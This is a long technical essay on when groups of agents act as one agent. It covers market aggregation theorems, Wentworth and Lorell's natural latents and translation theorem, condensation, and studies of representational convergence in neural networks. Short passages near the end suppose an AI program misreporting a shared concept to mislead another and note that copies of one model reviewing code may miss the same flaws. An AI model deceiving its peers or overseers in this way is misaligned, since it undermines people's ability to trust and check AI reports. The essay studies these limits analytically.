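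Soares replies that Wentworth is looking at the wrong outcomes. A market might have preferences over who holds which goods, but nobody should expect it to have preferences over the total number of peppers and mushrooms. A market can reasonably treat a gain for Alice differently from a gain for Bob, and this looks like a hidden state only to someone who counts the totals.

Wentworth answers with an example of two trades. In the first, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, so neither trade happens. Together, the trades would have given Alice two peppers and left Bob with what he started with. Soares responds that two sensible people would accept both trades, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper better off.

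Wentworth objects that utilities don't determine how to share such a gain. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten leaves her preferences unchanged, so adding her utility to Bob's gives an arbitrary answer. Soares agrees that the group also needs a shared view of what is fair. He mentions the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. A natural standard there gives each player a utility halfway between those of their best and worst deals, and rescaling the utilities doesn't affect it.

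He also argues that the traders don't always need side payments. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the merchant will offer a trade that gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, or one that does the reverse. If they both promise in advance to accept whichever trade comes up, each expects to gain $499,999.50. By the end, Wentworth drops the claim that intelligent agents can't combine into an agent. He still maintains that existing systems mostly don't, and that the pancreas and the thalamus, for example, won't be persuaded to start trading with each other.

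Soares is right that capable traders have a reason to look for such agreements, but side payments alone aren't enough. Alice and Bob refuse the 9.5 peppers even though they can compensate each other in any way they like. Accepting would make sense only if they expected a later offer to make up for the loss, so the agreement, like John and David's contract, depends on what they believe about future offers.

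### When a representative agent exists

In economics, a representative agent usually has to match what a market buys at given prices. Terence Gorman worked out when total purchases depend only on prices and total income, not on how that income is divided among consumers. As Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) state the result, this happens if and only if the consumers' Engel curves are all straight lines with a common slope. An Engel curve shows how much of a good someone buys at each income when prices stay the same.

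Alice and Bob fail this condition. Alice always spends two-thirds of her income on peppers, and Bob always spends one-third of his. If a mushroom costs 3 peppers and 3 peppers' worth of income moves from Alice to Bob, she buys 2 fewer peppers and a third of a mushroom less, while he buys 1 more pepper and two-thirds of a mushroom more. Together they buy 1 fewer pepper and a third of a mushroom more, although the market's total income is the same.

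A weaker kind of representative is much easier to find. Tastes are homothetic if someone whose income doubles buys twice as much of everything, as Alice, Bob and Carol all do. Edmund Eisenberg proved in 1961 that consumers with homothetic tastes and fixed incomes always buy the same total amounts as some single consumer. Unlike Gorman's representative, this one may change when the distribution of income changes. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, 2024) builds on Eisenberg's result.

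They show how to find the aggregate consumer from expenditure functions. A consumer's expenditure function E gives the least money that buys one unit of utility at each set of prices. If consumer k has a share βₖ of total income, then

ln E(aggregate) = Σ βₖ ln Eₖ.

Applying the formula to Alice and Bob gives Carol's expenditure function. If a pepper costs a and a mushroom costs b, Alice's expenditure function is proportional to a^(2/3) b^(1/3) and Bob's to a^(1/3) b^(2/3), once their utilities are rescaled so that doubling a bundle doubles its utility. At a price of 3, each of them owns goods worth 9 peppers, so their shares are equal and the average of the logarithms is the logarithm of a^(1/2) b^(1/2), which is Carol's expenditure function. As long as their incomes are equal, Alice and Bob together buy exactly what Carol would buy at any price.

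Yet Carol accepts the 9.5 peppers, while Alice and Bob refuse them. Eisenberg's result explains why. With equal incomes, the aggregate consumer ranks totals by the highest product of utilities that any division could achieve. For 18.5 peppers and 1.5 mushrooms, the division with the highest product raises Alice's utility from 6 to 8.72 and lowers Bob's from 3.46 to 2.48. The product rises from 20.8 to 21.7, so Carol accepts even though Bob loses. If Alice and Bob adopted this product as their standard of fairness and bound themselves to it, they would become a single agent with Carol's preferences. Rescaling either utility wouldn't change the result, which answers Wentworth's objection, but Bob would have to accept some losses.

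A representative can therefore predict what a market buys without sharing its members' preferences. *Beyond the Mean* (2024) calls a representative positive if it reproduces the market's demand, and normative if it also approximates consumers' average welfare. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev give an example in which a market with a total income of 3 always spends 1 on one good and 2 on another. The price of the first good rises from 1 to 32, and that of the second falls from 64 to 32. They measure each consumer's welfare change by the change in income that would have had the same effect at the old prices.

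If all the consumers have the same tastes, the price changes hurt them as much as losing half their income, or 1.5. But the same purchases could come from one person with an income of 1 who buys only the first good and another with an income of 2 who buys only the second. The first person then loses 31/32 and the second gains 2, for a total gain of 33/32. (The paper gives 63/32, an arithmetic error that doesn't affect the argument.) So someone who sees only the market's total purchases can't tell whether the price changes did more good than harm.

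Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, describes a more extreme case by the economist Michael Jerison, in which the representative prefers one of two situations while every consumer it represents prefers the other. Kirman also warns that a new rule affecting only some traders can change who the representative is, so the old one can't be used to predict the rule's effects.

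### The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem

Eisenberg's result assumes fixed incomes, but traders who own peppers or mushrooms become richer or poorer as prices change. Suppose one farmer owns 30 mushrooms and always uses three mushrooms with every pepper, while another owns 30 peppers and always uses three peppers with every mushroom. When the two goods cost the same, the farmers together want 30 of each. When a mushroom costs as much as three peppers, the mushroom farmer is richer and wants 9 peppers and 27 mushrooms, and the pepper farmer wants 15 peppers and 5 mushrooms. Together they now want 24 peppers and 32 mushrooms, so demand for mushrooms has risen even though their price relative to peppers has tripled.

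No single utility maximiser with definite preferences would choose this way. At equal prices, 24 peppers and 32 mushrooms would have cost less than the 30 of each that the farmers chose. At the higher price, they could still have afforded 30 of each but chose 24 and 32. Each farmer's choices satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, which rules out such reversals, but their combined choices violate it.

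In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed that this is not an unusual case. Their theorem concerns excess demand, the amount of each good that traders want at given prices minus the amount they own. Kirman lists three properties that carry over from individual traders to the market. Excess demand changes continuously with prices, depends only on relative prices, and always has a total value of zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they own.

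Debreu proved that no other properties carry over from individual traders to the market. For any function with these three properties, there is a set of ordinary traders whose total excess demand matches it at all prices above some small minimum, and the set needs no more traders than there are goods. Mantel showed that this holds even if every trader has homothetic tastes, as the two farmers do.

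A market may therefore have several equilibrium prices. Debreu says in his Nobel lecture that even strong assumptions about the individual traders can't guarantee a single one. So someone who knows exactly what each trader owns and wants may still be unable to predict where the price will settle.

### Averaging the members' utilities

Modellers often take a simpler route and assume that the whole population has the same kind of utility function as each of its members. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, test this assumption. They write V(x; a) for the utility of a person with allocation x and a characteristic a, such as tolerance for risk. In their definition, a representative agent has some characteristic ā such that, for weights λᵢ that add up to 1 and every possible allocation,

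Σ λᵢ V(xᵢ; aᵢ) = V(Σ λᵢ xᵢ; ā).

The weighted average of everyone's utility must equal the representative's utility for the average allocation. For example, if two equally weighted people both have a utility of √x for x dollars, their average utility is 1 when one has $4 and the other has nothing, but about 1.41 when both have $2. The average allocation is $2 in both cases, so no function of it can equal both values.

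Jackson and Yariv prove that such an agent exists only if everyone's utility has the form c·x + h(a), where c is the same for everyone. Each additional pepper is then worth the same amount, however many someone already has. This excludes almost every utility function economists use. It also excludes trade, because everyone would value a mushroom at the same number of peppers and have no reason to exchange anything.

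If the members share a single outcome, such as a public park, the condition is less strict. Utility must have the form h(a)f(x) + g(x), which still excludes people who differ in how heavily they discount the future. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) discusses an earlier result by Jackson and Yariv that in such groups, either one member dictates the group's choices, or the group changes its mind as time passes, or it sometimes rejects what every member prefers.

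For example, suppose one member values a payoff half as much for every year of delay, the other values it nine-tenths as much, and the group averages the two. The group prefers 13 units in six years, which it values at about 3.6, to 10 units in five years, which it values at about 3.1. Once five years have passed, it prefers 10 units immediately to 13 a year later, which it now values at 9.1. A merchant could charge the group a small fee to swap the 10 for the 13 at the start, then another to swap back five years later. A group that acts on its members' average utility can therefore be easier to exploit than one in which every member has a veto.

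### What inexploitability says about a market's goals

Some researchers have doubted that these theorems settle Wentworth's question. A commenter on his 2019 argument, who had searched the economics literature with the AI safety researcher Ryan Kidd, reported finding no general proof that markets lack a utility function, only a paper that excluded functions of a restricted form. A bounty for a general proof hadn't produced one either. According to notes from the search, Gorman's result and Jackson and Yariv's both restrict the form of the representative's utility, when the only assumption should be that the market's behaviour is coherent.

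This is a fair criticism of Jackson and Yariv, whose theorem doesn't exclude a representative with a different kind of utility from its members, but it is less fair to the wider literature. A market that violates the weak axiom has no utility function of any form over the goods it buys, and the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows that ordinary traders can produce such a market. However, the theorem shows only that some markets lack a utility function, not that most do. It also concerns purchases at posted prices, while Wentworth's argument concerns offers that a market accepts or refuses as a whole.

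The more recent *Equilibrium in closed constant-function market maker economies* (2026) comes closer to his setting. It studies people who trade with an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of assets and sets prices by a fixed formula based on what is in the pool. It examines when one utility function could reproduce the traders' combined behaviour for every starting pool, and derives a condition under which they all share the same homothetic preference. Otherwise, the curves showing the least the group needs to keep each member as well off as before may not fit any single utility function. Alice and Bob's two refusals are an example of this.

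The theorems also assume that each trader is a utility maximiser, which Wentworth doubts even for people. Chambers and Melkonyan (2018), in *Incomplete Preferences and Equilibrium in Contingent Markets*, study traders who aren't sure how likely events are and keep what they have unless a change looks better under every probability they consider reasonable. If their holdings are fixed, two such traders may refuse to insure each other even when they have identical preferences and face different risks. They may trade if they can first choose which risks to take, as a farmer does when deciding whether to invest in irrigation. A market of language-model programs could behave either way, since training doesn't guarantee that these programs have complete preferences.

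We therefore learn little about a market's goals from the fact that nobody can pump it. A merchant knows not to expect free peppers, but still doesn't know which offers the market will accept or whether a single goal explains them. An efficient market can also harm people outside it. If a company lets its AI programs trade computing time with one another, a steady price doesn't show that the group still has the same goals as last month. An engineer would also have to check which programs own the computing time and what each would do with more.

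## Two reasoners who model the same world

Members of a group can want different things and still describe the world in the same terms, as buyers and sellers do when they talk about a price. But it isn't obvious that they must share those terms. Two people who watch the same thermometers may make the same predictions for every reading, while one explains the readings by the temperature of the room and the other by a different set of hidden quantities. No reading could then show which explanation is correct.

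Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace this problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and ask when one reasoner can be certain that another's explanation contains her own. Their two reasoners, Alice and Bob, each have a model that assigns probabilities to the observations and to some latent variables. Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

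### Mediation and redundancy

The observations come in at least two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two batches of tosses of the same coin. A latent Λ mediates between the parts if someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by seeing the other. The error is the amount by which this fails, in bits:

ε_med = H(X₁ | Λ) − H(X₁ | X₂, Λ).

A latent is redundant if each part alone determines it. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a photograph of a bicycle is cut into small patches, and any one patch shows the bicycle's colour. The redundancy errors are the uncertainties about the latent that remain after seeing only one part, ε₁ = H(Λ | X₁) and ε₂ = H(Λ | X₂). A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy, exactly or with small errors.

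In the earlier example of a bag of two coins, the coin's identity mediates exactly between two tosses, but it is far from redundant because one toss leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. If each part is instead a batch of ten tosses, one batch leaves about 0.003 bits of uncertainty, so the coin's identity is very nearly a natural latent.

In this theory, "approximately determined" means that little entropy remains. In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell leave open whether this implies that some rule would usually give the right value. It does, because a standard inequality in information theory shows that the best guess is wrong with a probability of at most half the remaining entropy in bits. If 0.12 bits remain, the best guess is wrong at most 6% of the time. The converse is false, because a guess that is almost always right can still leave many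 bits uncertain if the latent has an enormous number of possible values.

### A mediator determines every redundant latent

Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another latent, Λ′, is redundant. The main theorem is that Λ determines Λ′. In the exact case, one person can calculate Λ′ from X₁ and another can calculate it from X₂, and they always get the same answer. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two answers are too. Two answers that always agree can be independent only if just one answer is possible, so the value of Λ fixes the value of Λ′.

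With errors, the argument becomes a matter of accounting. Take someone who knows only Λ and is still unsure about Λ′. Part of this uncertainty would remain even after seeing X₁, and that part is at most ε₁. The rest is information about Λ′ that X₁ would supply. Since X₂ gives all but ε₂ bits of Λ′, and X₁ has at most ε_med bits in common with X₂ once Λ is fixed, X₁ can supply at most ε_med + ε₂. Adding the parts gives

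H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂.

Wentworth and Lorell use one figure, ε_red, for both redundancy errors, which makes their bound ε_med + 2ε_red.

A natural latent is redundant, so every other mediator determines it and contains at least the same information. This makes it the smallest mediator. It is also a mediator, so it determines every other redundant latent and is the largest of those. Two natural latents over the same observations therefore determine each other and differ only in how they label the same information.

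Wentworth and Lorell suggest that these properties would lead many kinds of mind to use natural latents. A system that must predict one part of the world from another, but can pass on only a little information, has a reason to keep the smallest mediator. A system that must not rely on any single input has a reason to track redundant information. They offer this as intuition and don't prove it.

### The translation theorem

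The theorem about Alice and Bob assumes that they make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, that they divide the observations into these two parts in the same way, and that each one's latent mediates between the parts. They may disagree about anything else. Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

One direction is the result about smallest mediators. Bob's latent is a mediator, so it must determine any natural latent of Alice's. Bob's latent doesn't have to be natural, so it can include much that Alice ignores, as long as it accounts for all the dependence between the parts.

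The other direction depends on Bob being free to use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ mediates trivially, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in this case, X₁ alone must determine it. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. In the bag-of-coins example with two single tosses, Alice's latent might be which coin was drawn, while Bob's is the result of the first toss. Their predictions are identical, but Bob's latent leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

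This converse covers every latent Bob could use. If Alice knew, for instance, that Bob had too little memory to store X₁, some latents that aren't natural might also translate.

Agreement about how to divide the observations matters because the division can determine whether a reasoner needs a latent. Suppose two thermometers hang in one room and make independent errors that follow the same bell curve. If Alice treats the two readings as X₁ and X₂, the temperature explains why they are close, and each reading gives the temperature to within a degree or so. Bob might instead record the average of the readings and the difference between them. These contain the same information, but the difference consists only of the thermometers' errors and is independent of the average. Bob therefore has no dependence to explain and doesn't need a latent.

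The assumption that both reasoners make identical predictions is also hard to drop. In an example that Wentworth and Lorell gave in 2024, a channel carries a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the message arrives intact, and Bob is almost certain that only unrelated noise arrives, but each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. The message is very nearly a natural latent for Alice, and an empty latent is very nearly one for Bob, each with an error of about a billionth of a bit. Alice's latent therefore contains a million bits, while Bob's contains none. Longer messages widen this gap without moving the predictions further apart, so no bound on the gap can be proportional to the distance between predictions. The example is less worrying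 in practice, because a single test message would settle the disagreement.

### Two thousand tosses of one coin

In the paper's worked example, a third person, Carol, has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She tosses it 1,000 times and records the median, that is, whether heads or tails was more common. She then does the same with another 1,000 tosses.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result from the first batch is redundant to a good approximation, because the first batch gives it exactly and the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A batch of 1,000 tosses gives the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the majority is in real doubt for about 6% of coins, and for those the uncertainty is up to 1 bit.

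With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem implies that the bias determines the majority to within 0.116 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave tightening this to 0.058 bits as an exercise. The tighter figure follows from the bound with separate redundancy errors, because the first batch's error is zero. The true figure, which they don't give, is about 0.041 bits.

The majority isn't a natural latent, however. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and knowing only that heads were in the majority doesn't explain this similarity. The example illustrates how a mediator determines a redundant latent, but two reasoners could not use the majority alone to translate their whole account of the coin.

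### Which systems have a natural latent

Many systems have no natural latent, even approximately. An exact one requires a quantity that can be calculated from either X₁ or X₂ alone, always with the same result, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent once that quantity is fixed. Two photographs of a shallow tray of red and white marbles, taken before and after a thorough shake, meet this condition. Both show the same number of red marbles, and once that number is fixed, the first arrangement doesn't help predict the second. The number of red marbles is therefore a natural latent, and any account that fully explains the connection between the photographs must contain it. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents in other systems where one feature almost never changes and the rest becomes thoroughly mixed.

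The main physical example is a gas in a closed container. Any moderately large region of the gas gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is close to redundant. Given the temperature, the exact positions and speeds of molecules in regions that aren't too close together are approximately independent, because chaotic motion removes other connections between them. Temperature should therefore be an approximate natural latent, though the paper gives only an intuitive argument for this.

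The choice of parts affects the result, as 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias illustrate. An observer can learn very little about the bias from a single roll. Any 999 of the rolls give nearly the same estimate, but that satisfies only a weaker form of redundancy, in which all the parts except one determine the latent. Under this weaker form, the errors grow with the number of parts. Treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other gives much better bounds.

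A small error doesn't show that a latent is interesting. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* describes two latents that are always available, drawing on Harwood's work with Jeremy Gillen. One is a constant, which is perfectly redundant and has a mediation error equal to the information the two parts share. The other copies one of the parts, which makes it a perfect mediator, and its only error is the uncertainty that remains about that part once the other is known. If two files share only 0.1 bits of information, the constant is a natural latent with an error of 0.1 bits, but translating it from one reasoner to another achieves nothing. Reports of a natural latent should therefore include how much of the dependence it explains.

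### The critique of 2023 and Wentworth's reply

Wentworth had worked on natural abstraction for several years before he had these theorems. In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of the programme, with full proofs of results he had only sketched. They objected that the earlier theorems held only in infinite limits, while real minds form abstractions of finite systems. Those theorems also described which information an abstraction keeps but not how a mind would encode it, and several central claims had no proof. Almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, nobody had run a major experiment.

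Wentworth agreed with most of the theoretical criticism. He conceded that he had been overexcited in assuming that a constraint between the parts of a system implies a summary with only a few numbers, which may not be true in general. He defended his lack of rigour by arguing that carefully proving the wrong version of a claim wastes effort. He had run some simple experimental checks on small image-recognition networks, but he argued that the questions he was still unsure about were the ones where it is hardest to know whether an experiment measures the right thing.

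They disagreed more sharply about how to divide the world into variables. Wentworth thought that physics settles this well enough, because causes act locally, and nobody would combine the states of five distant patches of space into one variable. The reviewers replied that physicists often describe a set of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, so that each variable depends on all the particles. The two thermometers are a small example of this and support the reviewers' point. The problem may be easier to manage for AI programs than for minds in general, because an engineer can give every program the same two files.

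*Natural Latents* answers the objection about infinite limits, since its errors are in bits and apply to finite systems, but it doesn't answer the one about encoding. Even if Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, that function may be infeasible to compute. For example, Bob's latent might be a copy of hers encrypted with a public key. The encrypted copy fully determines the original, but recovering the original without the private key could take longer than the age of the universe. A commenter on the review made the related point that a claim about what all minds learn needs a theory of how much data and computation the learning takes.

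### Latents that include noise

Some latents nearly satisfy the conditions but contain randomness that the observations can't reveal. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a cold room, where a mirror may fog up and a person may get goose pimples. Given the temperature, the mirror and the skin are roughly independent. Seeing the skin after the mirror adds almost no information about the temperature, but neither gives the exact temperature. Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent stochastic. They call a latent deterministic if each part of the observations determines it.

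The translation guarantee holds only for deterministic latents. If Alice's latent could be stochastic, she could add private dice rolls to it, and no latent of Bob's would include those. Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, though, so it would be useful to know that a good deterministic latent exists whenever a good stochastic one does. In the cold room, the deterministic latent would be whether the temperature is low enough to fog the mirror, provided that goose pimples start at about the same temperature.

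Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of this in August 2025. It implied that the deterministic latent's errors would be at most nine times the stochastic one's. Two months later, Gillen and Harwood found a counterexample to a step that involves resampling, which means replacing a latent with a random value drawn from its distribution given one of the parts. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a version of the step with a different measure of error, but this didn't repair the whole proof.

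*Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, August 2026) proved the full result, that some deterministic latent has total errors of at most 1,771 times those of any stochastic latent. Lorell spent about a month getting language models to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof is too tangled for Lorell to explain in prose, but a commenter who had independently written down the same conjecture confirmed that the proof also works for that version. Commenters reduced the multiple to 698 and then to 96, and found that the smallest possible multiple is at least about 1.95. They also extended the result to more than two observations.

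Even a factor of 96 is too large for most purposes. If the stochastic errors add up to 0.001 bits, a deterministic latent is guaranteed to exist with errors of at most about 0.1 bits, which is useful. But if they add up to 0.01 bits, the bound is 0.96 bits, and a two-valued latent can hold at most one bit. Gillen's numerical tests on one family of distributions suggest that the deterministic errors are never more than about twice the stochastic ones. If so, proving a tighter bound would make the result much more useful.

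One commenter on Lorell's post wanted a stronger version of the claim, which would hold the mediation error fixed and limit only the redundancy error. That version is false. Another commenter replied with a counterexample from the language model Claude Opus 5, which the following numbers illustrate. Two programs each pass or fail a code change. Each passes half of all changes, and they agree 90% of the time, so their verdicts share 0.531 bits of information. A latent that copies the first verdict 1% of the time, at random, and is otherwise blank has a mediation error of 0.526 bits and a stochastic redundancy error of only 0.005 bits. A deterministic latent with a mediation error that low can't be a constant, because a constant has a mediation error of 0.531 bits. Every other function of the verdicts has redundancy errors that total at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times as much as the stochastic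 latent's.

### Ten programs in a line

The translation theorem is about two reasoners. Wentworth and Lorell don't claim that it extends to larger groups, where the result depends on what each reasoner observes.

If ten programs make the same predictions about the same X₁ and X₂, and each has a natural latent over them, the theorem applies separately to every pair of programs. The tenth program's latent determines the first program's latent as well as the second program's latent does, so adding programs doesn't weaken the result.

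Now suppose the programs form a line, and only neighbours share a pair of observations. Each program's latent has two possible values, such as whether or not a fault is serious, and the next program's latent determines it to within 0.116 bits, the bound from the coin example. The uncertainty about the first latent given only the tenth is at most the sum of the nine errors, or 1.04 bits. A two-valued latent can't hold more than 1 bit, so this bound rules nothing out. With the tighter figure of 0.058 bits, the nine errors add up to about 0.52 bits. This is a weak constraint, since a guess could still be wrong up to 26% of the time. With 18 links, the tighter bound also exceeds 1 bit.

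The programs can still have the concept when the bound is useless. If each link independently reverses the value 1.6% of the time, which corresponds to 0.116 bits, the values at the two ends of the line differ only about 12% of the time. The theorem can't guarantee this because it also has to allow for the worst possible combination of errors.

The agents in an AI team often work roughly in sequence, where the first reads the raw data and each later one reads only the previous agent's summary. The calculation is a reason to give every agent the original data as well. A controller can do this easily, and a group of peers can use a shared folder, but agents with different owners may have no common data beyond the messages they exchange.

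### Condensation

Even when everyone sees the same data, a single natural latent may not be enough to describe it. Suppose three servers keep logs. A power cut appears in all three logs, a failure of a shared disk appears in logs 1 and 2, and each log also records one event of its own. All five events are independent and each has a 50% chance of happening, so each carries 1 bit. The power cut is redundant across the three logs, but it doesn't mediate between them, because logs 1 and 2 also share information about the disk. The power cut and the disk failure together do mediate, but they aren't redundant, because log 3 contains nothing about the disk. So the three logs have no exact natural latent, although each pair of logs has one.

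Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, handles such cases by allowing many latents, each attached to some of the observations. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with the example of an information desk. The clerk keeps notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions, and must fetch every notebook tagged with any question a visitor asks. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. A notebook on differential equations should be tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, since copying its contents into two notebooks would make the clerk fetch the same text twice whenever a visitor asked about both.

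The best arrangement for the three logs has one notebook for the power cut, one for the disk failure and one for each private event. The table compares the number of bits fetched under this arrangement and two worse ones.

| Where the disk failure is recorded | Log 1 | Log 3 | Logs 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a notebook tagged for logs 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| With the power cut, tagged for all three logs | 3 | 3 | 4 |
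| Copied into the private notebooks of logs 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

No arrangement can fetch fewer bits than the entropy of the logs requested, which is 3, 2 and 4 bits here. Eisenstat calls an arrangement perfect if it achieves this minimum for every possible set of questions. He proves that two people with perfect arrangements must agree on their concepts in the sense that each concept, taken together with all the more general ones above it, is a function of the other person's version. The more general concepts have to be included because someone could replace the disk notebook with one that records whether the disk failure and the power cut had the same answer. By itself this notebook doesn't show whether the disk failed, but together with the power-cut notebook it does.

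*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that any natural latent can be turned into a condensation with at most twice the error, and that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. Conversely, a condensation gives a natural latent for any group of observations, but in general only in the weaker sense, where all the observations except one are needed to recover it.

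Condensation therefore suits a system of many parts better than a single natural latent does, but it keeps the most demanding condition. In a perfect arrangement, any one of the observations a latent contributes to must determine it. Eisenstat also has a theorem for imperfect arrangements, where some information may have ended up in neighbouring concepts. One person's concept may then match only a larger cluster of the other's concepts.

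### Shared concepts, different aims

Copies of one language model that read the same files come close to meeting the translation theorem's assumptions, but they would probably share concepts anyway. The theorem is more useful for programs from different developers. An engineer can give these programs the same files and compare their forecasts, but it is much harder to find a program's internal summary and check that it accounts for all the dependence between two files.

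Even if the assumptions hold, the programs may still have opposite goals. A purchasing program and a pricing program can both represent the price of ink perfectly, while the first tries to lower it and the second tries to raise it. The theorem doesn't involve utilities, so even complete agreement about concepts doesn't show that a group will act as one agent.

The theorem also does not guarantee honest communication. It shows that Bob's latent contains Alice's, but Bob may still misreport it, and a shared concept may make it easier for him to mislead her. Wentworth and Lorell point out that even honest reasoners still have to discover which words refer to which latents.

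There may also be no natural latent for the thing that matters most. Suppose the two programs that agree on 90% of code changes are trying to detect a hidden flaw. If half of all changes have one and each program is right about 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, the presence of the flaw mediates exactly between the verdicts. But each verdict alone leaves about 0.30 bits of uncertainty about whether the flaw is present, so the theorem allows another mediator to leave as much as 0.60 of the 1 bit unknown. More tests by each program would reduce this, as longer batches of tosses help to identify a coin, but only if the programs' mistakes are independent. If both are copies of one language model and miss the same flaws, the presence of a flaw no longer explains all of their agreement, and mediation fails too.

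## Neural networks trained separately

If two programs' latents meet the assumptions of the translation theorem, one program's concepts are a function of the other's. Researchers study whether training produces such latents by comparing networks' representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes from an input on the way to its output. If networks trained on different data have similar representations, that is some evidence that they share concepts.

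### The platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or sound. They named this the platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the objects people see are shadows of ideal forms.

The researchers tested for convergence using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represents most similarly. For its caption, they found the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of image-caption pairs that appear on both lists. Stronger language models had higher scores, which suggested that they were converging with the vision models.

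*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the size of networks can by itself raise some similarity scores. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two networks arrange the whole set of test items. Even for unrelated networks, its score rises as their representations gain more dimensions relative to the number of test items. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, which gives more opportunities for a high score by chance.

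To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions, so that they no longer matched the images, and recalculated the best score each time. They rescaled the real score so that 0 is the level that 95% of the shuffled scores fall below and 1 is still a perfect match. If that level is 0.25, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between ability and the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which items they represent as neighbours, but not in the distances between those items.

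### Ten neighbours among fifteen million

The agreement about neighbours may also be partly due to the small number of images compared. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, because the set contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with many more images. With 1,024 image–caption pairs, their vision and language models scored 0.135, an average of about 1.35 shared neighbours out of ten. With 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008, so at most 8% of the test items had any neighbour in common. In the larger set, the vision model might match a car to another in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car.

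A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level. (The paper's figure of about 800 seems to use the chance level for one million pairs.) But identical representations would agree regardless of the number of images, and pairs of models both trained on text or both on images still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language models also remains stable if the number of neighbours is always 1% of the collection. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

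Koepke and colleagues also tested whether newer language models continue the trend of 2024. They don't on four tests of reasoning and knowledge, where extending the old trend line predicts their scores worse than using their average. The trend partly continues on two measures closely related to predicting the next word. The researchers kept the vision model fixed, so the result doesn't show what happens when both kinds of model improve.

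Another test used longer captions, in case short ones had left out what the vision models could see. Agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Across all the images, the vision and language models agreed on which pairs were more alike only 51–58% as well as good vision models agreed with one another. The paper's claim that the disagreement is mostly about fine detail is less clearly supported. Agreement was 77–85% of the level among vision models within a single category, such as one breed of dog, and about 84% between the averages of whole categories.

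In other 2026 tests, the result also depends on how strict the comparison is and which items it uses. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) requires models to agree, within a set tolerance, on how similar two items are. As the tolerance shrinks, agreement weakens both among near neighbours and across the whole collection. For the whole collection, the number of model pairs that agree significantly more than chance falls from 196 of 204 at a tolerance of 0.001 to 123 at 0.0001. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how much vision models agree about each image, and finds that choosing images by this measure can raise or lower agreement between vision and language models.

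The most encouraging result for teams of language models comes from a text-only comparison. When six language models read the same captions, their rankings of which captions within a category were most alike correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even between models from different families.

### Translation without paired examples

If language models organise text so similarly, it may be possible to translate between their representations. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between two models' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a passage of text. They had no passage that both models had embedded, so they couldn't match examples as a translator would with a bilingual text.

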